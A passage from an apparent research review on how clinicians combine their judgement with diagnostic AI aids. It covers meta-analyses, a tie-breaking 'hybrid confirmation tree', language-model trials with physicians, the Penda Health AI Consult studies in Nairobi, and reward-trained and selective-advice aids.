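The first term is what the error would be if every cue were new, and the second is the error that overlap adds. The unaided clinician's error is $1/(n_0+n_H)$ and the aid's is $1/(n_0+n_A)$.

Take the earlier example, in which general knowledge is worth 5 cues, the clinician has 20, and the clinician already has 75% of the aid's cues. The table shows errors as a percentage of the unaided clinician's error, so lower is better:

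| Aid's cues | Aid alone | Clinician who neglects the overlap | Clinician who uses the advice perfectly | Clinician who neglects the overlap and gives the advice a quarter of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 104 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 167 | 102 | 97 | 97 |
| 20 | 100 | 93 | 90 | 94 |
| 25 | 83 | 88 | 83 | 92 |

The third column shows the regimes that Amin's group describe. When the aid is weak, the clinician does worse with the advice than without it (*impairment*), because the aid adds little new evidence and the clinician becomes too confident in the old evidence. Above 12.5 cues, the new evidence outweighs this harm, and the clinician does better with the advice (*augmentation*). From there until about 23 cues, the aided clinician also does better than the aid alone (*complementarity*). Above about 23 cues, the best choice is to let the aid decide (*automation*), although the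 clinician still does better with the advice than without it.

The regimes depend on the overlap. If the clinician already has less than half of the aid's cues, even a weak aid helps. The general threshold for augmentation is $(n_0+n_H)(2\lambda-1)$ cues, which is below zero when $\lambda$ is under one half. Complementarity is impossible above

$$\bar\lambda = \frac12 + \frac{n_H}{2(n_0+n_H)},$$

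or 90% in this example. The best choice is then whichever of the clinician and the aid has more information. A new aid that has learned mainly from its users' choices could easily start out in the worst position, with little information of its own and a large overlap.

Amin and colleagues conclude that if aids keep improving and people don't learn to use them better, the aid alone must eventually outperform the clinician who uses it. A clinician who used the advice perfectly would never do worse than the aid, so the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about people. It also assumes that clinicians give the aid's answer its full weight, while the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave it about a quarter. The last column applies that discount to the same example. With a weak aid, the discount removes almost all the harm of double counting, and the clinician does about as well as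 a perfect user. With a strong aid, it does a lot of harm because the clinician ignores evidence that really is new. Clinicians are therefore right to discount advice from weak aids, but they have to stop doing so as aids improve.

### What the experiments add up to

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The researchers expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

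| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
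| The same, where the AI alone was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the stronger of the two working alone would have done better still. Diagnosis is usually a choice between fixed options, the type of task on which human-AI combinations did worst. The gain in creative tasks comes from only 34 results and may be zero.

The most important finding here is that the effect of combining people with AI depended on which was stronger alone. Vaccaro's group illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The meta-analysis suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at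 knowing when to trust themselves. That may be true, but part of the difference would appear anyway, because people who mostly keep their own answers do well when those answers are better than the AI's.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because choosing the better of two measured scores tends to pick one inflated by luck. Someone planning a real system also has to decide in advance whether the clinician or the AI is stronger. The correction would probably be small, and it could hardly explain a gap as large as −0.54.

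The pattern has persisted with more capable AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

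Reviews of medical AI can reach more favorable conclusions because they often examine only whether AI helps clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for clinicians working with AI. Clinicians may do better with AI than without it even when the AI would do better alone. The studies also defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

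### Clinicians against both baselines

Khosravi and Huo studied both questions with the same data, and in all six of their settings the aided clinicians scored between the unaided clinicians and the model. The four chest X-ray settings use data from Agarwal's experiment, and the two melanoma settings use data from a study in which clinicians diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The gains below are differences in the Brier reward. The last column shows how far the advice moved the clinicians' score towards the model's.

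| Setting | Readings | Aided minus unaided clinician | Aided clinician minus model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, sessions weeks apart, no history | 1,980 | +0.006 | −0.018 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, sessions weeks apart, with history | 1,977 | +0.002 | −0.014 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, advice after first reading, no history | 875 | +0.019 | −0.025 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, advice after first reading, with history | 875 | +0.011 | −0.016 | 40% |
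| Melanoma, advice | 1,508 | +0.084 | −0.021 | 80% |
| Melanoma, advice with explanations | 1,508 | +0.071 | −0.033 | 68% |

In the two chest X-ray settings with a patient history, the gain over unaided clinicians was too small to distinguish from zero. The clinicians who saw the history performed worse than the model, even though the model didn't have it.

These results are directly relevant to aids that learn from clinicians, because both models did so. The chest X-ray model learned from radiologists' reports. The melanoma model learned from features that dermatologists had marked on images after being told the biopsy result, so it drew on outcomes as well as clinicians' judgements. Clinicians did better with these aids than without them, but on average they would have done better still by copying the aid's probability.

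There are two reasons for caution. The six settings come from only two experiments, so they are not independent confirmations, and the clinicians judged some cases more than once. The Brier reward also penalises overconfidence heavily. A clinician who recognises a disease but says "95%" when "75%" would be justified scores worse than a model with better-calibrated probabilities, even if both would make the same diagnosis. The colorectal and ulcerative colitis studies, which counted correct diagnoses, did show complementarity, so Khosravi and Huo's result does not hold for all clinical work.

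### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

People may use advice badly because the experiments rarely let them find out how good it is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session, with a median of 30 cases and no practice or feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback.

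These are the reanalysed results for the combination against the better of the person and the AI:

| Conditions | Results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made a difference mainly when the AI also explained its answers. This makes sense because an explanation can persuade people even when the answer is wrong, and they can learn which explanations to trust only by seeing the outcomes. It may also be why explanations had no overall effect in the original meta-analysis, which combined conditions with and without feedback.

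The evidence is suggestive at best. Both intervals for conditions with feedback include zero, and the most favourable estimate comes from 24 results. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so tasks that make feedback easy may simply be tasks on which people and AI combine well. The reanalysis may also understate the benefit, because most studies reported an average over all cases, including the first ones, before participants had learned anything. In the three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task offered clues to when the AI was right.

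Even if feedback works, hospitals will find it hard to provide. An experimenter can reveal the right answer after each case, but a radiologist may wait months to learn what a shadow was, and may never find out if nobody orders a biopsy. Missing outcomes therefore make it hard for clinicians to learn about the aid, as well as for the aid to learn from clinicians.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

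A hospital can avoid the problem of bad advice-taking by not giving advice. In the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A clinician and the aid each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second clinician judges the case and breaks the tie.

The procedure is a majority vote of two clinicians and a machine, in which the second clinician votes only if the first disagrees with the machine. A person always endorses the final answer, which matters where the law requires a clinician to decide. The procedure also needs no data on past outcomes, unlike the best combined rule in the four-group example.

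If all errors are unrelated and the two clinicians are equally accurate, it is easy to work out when this beats everyone alone. The procedure corrects the aid when both clinicians are right and the aid is wrong, and it spoils the aid's right answer when both clinicians are wrong. With $p_H$ for each clinician's accuracy and $p_A$ for the aid's, it beats the aid when

$$(1-p_A)\,p_H^2 > p_A\,(1-p_H)^2.$$

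By the same reasoning, the procedure beats a single clinician whenever the aid is right more than half the time. If the clinicians are right 75% of the time, it beats both a single clinician and the aid alone when the aid's accuracy is between 50% and 90%. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, the procedure is right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the clinician who receives advice in the earlier calculation. If the clinicians are right only 60% of the time, the upper limit on the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 69%.

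Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on their ten datasets, which contain 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. For each case, they took the aid's answer and every possible pair of people who had judged it without advice, and calculated how often the procedure would have been right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had received the advice. The procedure did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of about 4.5. The four medical datasets were:

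| Task | Gain over giving advice (points) | 95% interval | Clinicians per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 109 clinicians | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 1.33 |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 1.35 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 1.20 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 1.25 |

The gain comes from the way the procedure settles disagreements. In about 21% of all cases the aid was right and the first person wrong. The tiebreaker sided with the aid in 71% of these, whereas people who saw the advice adopted it in only 34%. In another 13% the aid was wrong and the first person right. Here the procedure did worse, because the tiebreaker rejected the aid's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for the people with advice. The net effect is roughly

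$$0.21 \times (0.71-0.34) - 0.13 \times (0.80-0.47) \approx 0.035,$$

or three to four points. The procedure wins because the aids were right far more often than wrong. With a poor aid, people's reluctance to change their minds would be an advantage.

Four of the datasets also had a total of 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers. The procedure did better than advice with explanations in 11 of them, about as well in two and worse in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people could detect only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance. For the skin cancer specialists, advice with explanations worked no better than plain advice.

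The procedure helped the least accurate people most. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, it beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate third. The gain also depended on how accurate the tiebreaker was. People in the least accurate third gained 17 points over advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but lost about one point when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgement and senior doctors settle the disagreements.

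The procedure beat the usual way of giving advice but did not always achieve complementarity. In the datasets where people with advice had done worse than the AI alone, it narrowed the gap without always closing it. Some of the gain must come from the extra person who gives a second opinion. Across the ten datasets, 20% to 49% of cases needed one, including 20% to 35% in the medical tasks. A fair test would give the same extra hours to the clinicians who receive advice, but the study did not include that comparison.

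The study also did not run the procedure live, but assembled it from what people had decided on their own, without knowing that these judgements would be used to break a tie. A real tiebreaker knows that a colleague and a machine have disagreed, and may guess which judgement is the machine's. This could make the tiebreaker more careful, or more inclined to side with the colleague.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compare the procedure with another benchmark, a majority vote of three people. In six datasets, two of them on skin cancer, the procedure was up to 10 points more accurate than the vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. Developers can also shift the balance between missed cases and false alarms by setting the aid to flag cases more or less readily, without retraining the clinicians.

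They also calculated how the procedure performs when errors are related. It had the best chance of beating both the machine and the majority vote when people and machine were about equally accurate and tended to err on different cases. When people agreed closely with each other and with the machine, the procedure never beat both.

The main weakness of the procedure is that an aid trained only on clinicians' choices will tend to make the same mistakes they do. If the first clinician and the aid both miss a faint tumour, they agree, and the second clinician never sees the scan. An aid that learned from biopsies would work better here, even with the same overall accuracy.

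Keeping the judgements apart does help an aid that goes on learning, because the clinician's first answer is always made without advice, as the dominance argument requires. An aid trained on choices that clinicians made after seeing its advice would partly be learning from its own advice.

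## Trials of language models with clinicians

Most language models tested with clinicians do not learn from them. The models are trained mainly on text, and a doctor who rejects a model's advice will usually get similar advice the next time. These trials therefore test how well clinicians work with a capable model, but not whether the model improves by learning from clinicians' choices. They also leave out part of the dominance argument, because nobody uses past outcomes to work out how much weight the clinician's opinion deserves.

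### A chatbot next to the usual resources

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a random half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. Across the 244 completed cases, the median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

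The researchers also gave GPT-4 the six cases directly, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without the chatbot. The confidence interval for that difference is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model gave only 18 answers.

Graders, who did not know whose answers they were reading, gave up to 19 points per case. Fifteen were for naming three plausible diagnoses and the findings for and against each, two for the final diagnosis, and two for sensible next steps, so the scores are not the share of cases diagnosed correctly. Some of the model's lead may come from more complete written answers, since it can answer every part in seconds while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave some parts thin. On the final diagnosis, physicians with the chatbot had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer than physicians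 without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8.

It is not clear why the physicians gained so little from a tool that scored so well. All 22 whose chat transcripts survived had used it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have prompted it poorly, since they had no training, while the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists other proposed explanations, such as physicians sticking to their first impression or dismissing correct suggestions, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

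GPT-4 did help with a different task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 physicians decided how to manage the patients in five cases, again with or without the chatbot. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians with the chatbot scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. Management questions often have several acceptable answers, so a chatbot that lists considerations may help more with them than with identifying one disease. The different scoring could also explain the contrast.

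### Who goes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) redesigned the interaction in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* because of the poor result with the plain chatbot. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions rather than retraining it. The model analysed the case, compared its diagnoses with the clinician's in a table that marked agreements and disagreements, briefly criticised each diagnosis, and invited the clinician to discuss them.

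Seventy clinicians took part, with the same cases and scoring as in the earlier trial. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them.

| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Clinicians with a plain chatbot | 76% | |
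| Clinician first, then AI | | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | | 85% |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

Clinicians scored higher with the AI whether they saw its analysis before or after writing their own answers. The 3-point gap between the two groups could be chance, but those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who answered first, the score on these four points rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Both groups scored slightly below the AI alone, but these differences could be chance. The AI therefore improved clinicians' performance (augmentation), but there is no evidence of complementarity.

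It is uncertain how much the AI helped the clinicians. The score "without AI" comes from clinicians who answered each case before seeing the AI's answer and then had a second look. No group had a second look without the AI, so some of the 7-point gain may have come from thinking again. Everett's team credit the improvement over the earlier trial to their design, since the AI alone scored about the same in both. That is plausible, but the participants had more experience with such tools a year later, and the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to a plain chatbot for comparison.

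The order of events also appeared to affect the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases in which the clinician went first, and in 3% of the others. The model had instructions to disregard the clinician's answer, but that answer apparently influenced its list anyway. The 3% is surprisingly low, given that those clinicians could read the AI's list before writing their own, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

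If the model does lean towards the clinician, showing it the clinician's answer increases the information overlap between the two, and its agreement is weak evidence that the clinician is right. A simple remedy is to have the model analyse the case in a separate session without the clinician's opinion, as the hybrid confirmation tree does, and then combine the two answers.

### Clinicians' diagnoses as an input

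Clinicians' opinions can also improve the diagnoses of a model that responds to them. *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance in solving complex clinical cases* (Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians listed possible diagnoses without help. The researchers then gave the physicians' lists to the models and the best model's list to the physicians.

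When given the combined lists of several physicians, the models more often ranked the correct diagnosis first and more often included it somewhere in their list. A single physician's list helped less reliably and sometimes made a model worse. The physicians also became more accurate after they read the list from o1, the strongest model. Their own lists grew slightly longer, while the correct diagnosis stayed at about the same position in them.

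This is the closest that language-model research has come to testing the clinician's intuition as an input, but it differs in two ways from the setup in the dominance argument. First, each model used the physician's list without having learned from outcomes how far to trust it, so one physician's mistaken list could pull the model away from a correct answer. Second, the physicians had read the same written cases as the models and had never met the patients, so their lists could reflect skill and experience but no observations missing from the record.

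Combined lists probably do better because individual physicians' oversights average out. A disease that four out of five physicians mention is more likely to be correct than one that only one mentions, and a model given all five lists can use that difference.

### Pooling diagnoses made separately

The gain from pooling diagnoses is easier to see when they are made independently. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study Zöller led on more than 2,100 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, which supplies the correct diagnoses. Medical professionals and five language models had produced over 40,000 diagnoses for these cases. The researchers converted them to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease counted as one, and simulated groups of people, groups of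 models and mixed groups.

The groups of models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average. Adding a single model to a group of people improved the result, as did adding a person to a group of models, and the most accurate groups contained several of each. Zöller's team attribute this to people and models making different kinds of errors. When the models failed, a person often knew the right answer, and vice versa.

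An invented example shows how differing errors produce the gain. Suppose two doctors are each right in 60% of cases and a model in 70%, with unrelated errors. Each names one disease, the most common answer wins, and the model's answer stands if all three differ. Suppose also that there are so many possible diseases that two wrong answers never match. The group then fails only when the model is wrong and at most one doctor is right, so its accuracy is

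$$1 - 0.3 \times (1 - 0.6^2) \approx 0.81,$$

which is well above the model's 70%.

If the question is only whether the patient has one particular disease, two doctors who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer, and they outvote the model. On such questions, the group is right only when at least two of its three members are, which happens 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone is right. This is a reason to expect pooling to help more with open-ended diagnosis than with yes-or-no decisions, and the researchers say their result applies particularly to open-ended questions.

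The source of the extra opinions matters too. If two weaker models replace the two doctors in the example and fail wherever the first model fails, a vote among the three can be right at most 70% of the time, because all three are wrong in the other 30% of cases. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well share more mistakes with each other than with a doctor.

Real gains will be smaller than in the example, since some cases are hard for everyone. The groups in the study were simulated from separate answers to written cases, without the practical problems of collecting several opinions while a patient waits. Models have improved since then.

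### The average gain across studies

An early version of *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a meta-analysis by Feuerriegel and several co-authors, found that physicians with a language model were more accurate on average than physicians without one, by a Hedges' g of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29). It covered 15 studies up to June 2025, with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. An update by Tretow, Feuerriegel and others covers 42 studies up to June 2026. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports the update's result as 0.22 (interval 0.18 to 0.27).

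If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.22 means that the average physician with a model would outscore about 59% of physicians without one. The estimate barely changed when the number of studies nearly tripled, although the models improved a great deal in that year. Better models may not help physicians much if physicians keep using them in the same way. But published studies lag behind the models by a year or more, so the newest systems probably contribute little to the average. Most of the studies used simulated settings, and the benefit varied widely between specialties and models. The pooled result covers only the use of models to assist physicians.

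Models working without a clinician are becoming harder for generalists to beat. Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026).

Specialists can still compete in their own field. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested a medical language model called PULSE, which can search the scientific literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease:

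| | Correct diagnosis named first | Correct diagnosis among four |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 23% | 31% |
| Junior specialists | 35% | 58% |
| PULSE | 57% | 79% |
| One senior specialist | 66% | 83% |

The senior specialist's lead over PULSE could be due to chance, and one person can't represent all senior specialists. Five junior specialists then diagnosed the cases again after reading PULSE's answers, and all five improved. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors where PULSE had disagreed with them. They also sometimes switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one from PULSE.

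Huang and colleagues argue that PULSE is particularly useful for rare diseases because its accuracy holds up where physicians' accuracy declines. With each step towards rarer diseases, the junior specialists' odds of a correct diagnosis fell by 31% and PULSE's by 22%. Only the specialists' decline was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because a similar decline would be harder to detect in one model than in several specialists.

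### A background check in Nairobi clinics

All of these studies used written cases that someone had already condensed to the relevant facts. The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who often has no specialist to consult.

To get feedback from Penda's first language-model tool, clinicians had to press a button and choose the type they wanted, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that they did so in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (47%) over three months in 2024. In January 2025, Penda replaced the tool with a new version, AI Consult, which checks the record automatically whenever the clinician finishes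 a section but leaves every decision to the clinician. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell signals optional advice, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table gives approximate error rates after the first month, worked out from the published reductions:

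| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The first-month reductions for diagnosis and treatment are small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool then left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the comparison group, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda later sped up the software, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The same model therefore helped much more after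 the clinic worked on how people used it.

The panel judged the visits from the clinicians' notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. Two panel members who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, and some of its employees were authors.

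Penda telephoned patients eight days later, and only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference may be due to chance.

A larger trial then measured the effect on patients between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda and followed 9,691 of their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis that was later discovered. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not.

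The raw failure rate was lower in the comparison group, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The two results can differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for instance, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, which was optimistic for clinics where treatment failed in only one patient in 50. Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR, in *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

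Expert reviewers again preferred the work of clinicians who had the tool. Across 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult (interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Most illnesses in primary care get better whatever the diagnosis, so a real improvement in diagnosis could easily leave the 14-day outcome unchanged. The trial did not show that AI Consult improved antibiotic prescribing or detection of high blood pressure, for which the right action is easier to define.

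The clinicians also left much of the advice unused. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had fully followed the advice in at most 195 of these, so in at least 521 they followed it only partly or not at all. Since most of the advice was good, the clinicians' main problem was probably that they relied on it too little. Neither Nairobi study measured how well the model would have done alone, so neither can test complementarity.

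One visit shows how a clinician and a model can together achieve something that neither would alone. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert pointed out his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She listened, heard a murmur, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The model could not listen to his heart, and Njeri said that she would have sent him home without the alert. It helped by prompting her to collect a fact that the record lacked. This is only an anecdote, and Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time.

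### Clinicians who learned from the alerts

AI Consult did not update itself from Penda's clinicians, although staff rewrote its instructions in response to the clinicians' complaints. Negative ratings of its responses fell from about 13% of clinicians' ratings in the first weeks of the 2025 study to between 4% and 7% afterwards. There is better evidence that clinicians learned from the tool. Among clinicians who had it, the share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Because a first check comes before any advice on that part of the visit, Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that the tool usually caught. Earlier alerts in the same visit could have improved later entries, but the decline also appeared in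 history-taking, the first part of a visit.

Red alerts reflect the model's assessment, so clinicians may partly have learned how to avoid them. Penda had instructed the model to flag missing vital signs, for example, and a clinician can avoid that alert by filling in a form more carefully, which is a real but limited improvement. But the alerts did track errors that physicians recognised. The panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits whose last diagnosis check was red, compared with 21% when it was green.

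Penda's coaching took place during the same weeks, so the tool may not have caused all of the improvement. The study also did not test whether clinicians still made fewer mistakes without the tool. If they did, their unaided judgement would have improved, and a later comparison of the same clinicians with and without AI Consult would understate how much the tool had helped them.

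## Aids and users that adapt to each other

The Nairobi clinicians learned from AI Consult, but its model did not learn from them. The experimental aids described next do learn from their users, but mostly about how to help them, such as which errors users most want to avoid or when they need advice. The aids get their knowledge of the right answers from other sources.

### Learning which errors matter most

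Missing a melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, is much worse than removing a harmless mole. Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) trained a decision aid to take this difference into account in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*. Three dermatologists wrote a *reward table*, which assigns points to every combination of true and suggested diagnosis. The team had already trained an ordinary neural network to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion from 10,015 images. They then trained a second program on top of it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the highest rewards. For each training image, the program suggested a diagnosis and received the corresponding points from the table.

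If $p(d)$ is the probability of diagnosis $d$ and $R(d,a)$ the reward for answering $a$ when the truth is $d$, the best answer is the one that maximises

$$\sum_d p(d)\,R(d,a).$$

Suppose, using invented values, that a correct answer earns 1 point, calling a mole a melanoma loses 1, and calling a melanoma a mole loses 5. For a lesion with a 30% chance of being a melanoma, the answer "mole" scores 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 points on average and "melanoma" scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The aid should therefore answer "melanoma" here and whenever the probability of melanoma is above 25%.

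On 1,511 test images, the reward-trained program recognised 79.5% of melanomas, against 61.4% for the ordinary network, and its average accuracy was about the same. The team then asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images without help and again with the probabilities from one of the two programs:

| | Unaided | With ordinary aid | With reward-trained aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
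| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best treatment decision | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |

Dermatologists did better with the reward-trained aid than without an aid and, at least on melanoma, better than with the ordinary aid. Part of the gain over unaided work may come from looking at each image a second time, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two aids. The experiment did not test complementarity, because the programs were scored on a different mix of cases from the one the dermatologists saw.

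Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary. If the ordinary network's probabilities are good, a hospital can get a similar effect by lowering the probability at which it acts, as in the 25% rule above. When the only options were to remove a lesion or leave it, thresholds supplied by ten experts caught 85.4% of melanomas, similar to the 82.5% caught with reinforcement learning. When local treatment was also an option, the thresholds did better, mismanaging 5.2% of the malignant or precancerous lesions, compared with 13.4% for reinforcement learning.

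The program trained with rewards did better in a harder task involving 524 high-risk patients with many moles each. It considered all of a patient's lesions together and selected 34 of the 55 melanomas for removal, compared with 27 for the lowest threshold. It selected more than three harmless lesions for removal in 23 patients, compared with 98 patients for the threshold. But it also assigned 3,045 harmless lesions to follow-up monitoring.

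This aid learned clinicians' view of how bad each error is. The diagnoses it trained on did not depend on its users' choices, so it could not pick up their diagnostic mistakes. Barata and colleagues acknowledge that it left out patients' own preferences.

### Learning when to advise

An aid can also learn when to withhold advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, studied predictions of the risk that a defendant released before trial would reoffend or miss the court date. They had a risk algorithm and 6,250 predictions that people had made without it. For each prediction, they noted whether the algorithm had been closer to the truth than the person, then trained a second model to predict this from the case, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate. The aid gives advice only when the second model predicts that the algorithm will be closer.

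The experiment had 1,096 online participants, none recruited for legal expertise, who each judged 50 defendants. They made a first estimate alone. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect. The first score is 1 minus the squared error, and the second is 1 minus the absolute error.

| Advice | Squared-error score | Plain-error score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| At random times | 0.755 | 0.578 |
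| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Whenever the algorithm really was closer | 0.825 | 0.653 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.80 | about 0.60 |

The learned policy did better than both unaided people and constant advice. It did about as well as the algorithm alone, scoring worse on one measure and better on the other. The result in the fifth row depends on knowing the truth in advance, so it is an upper limit for this approach that can't be reached in practice.

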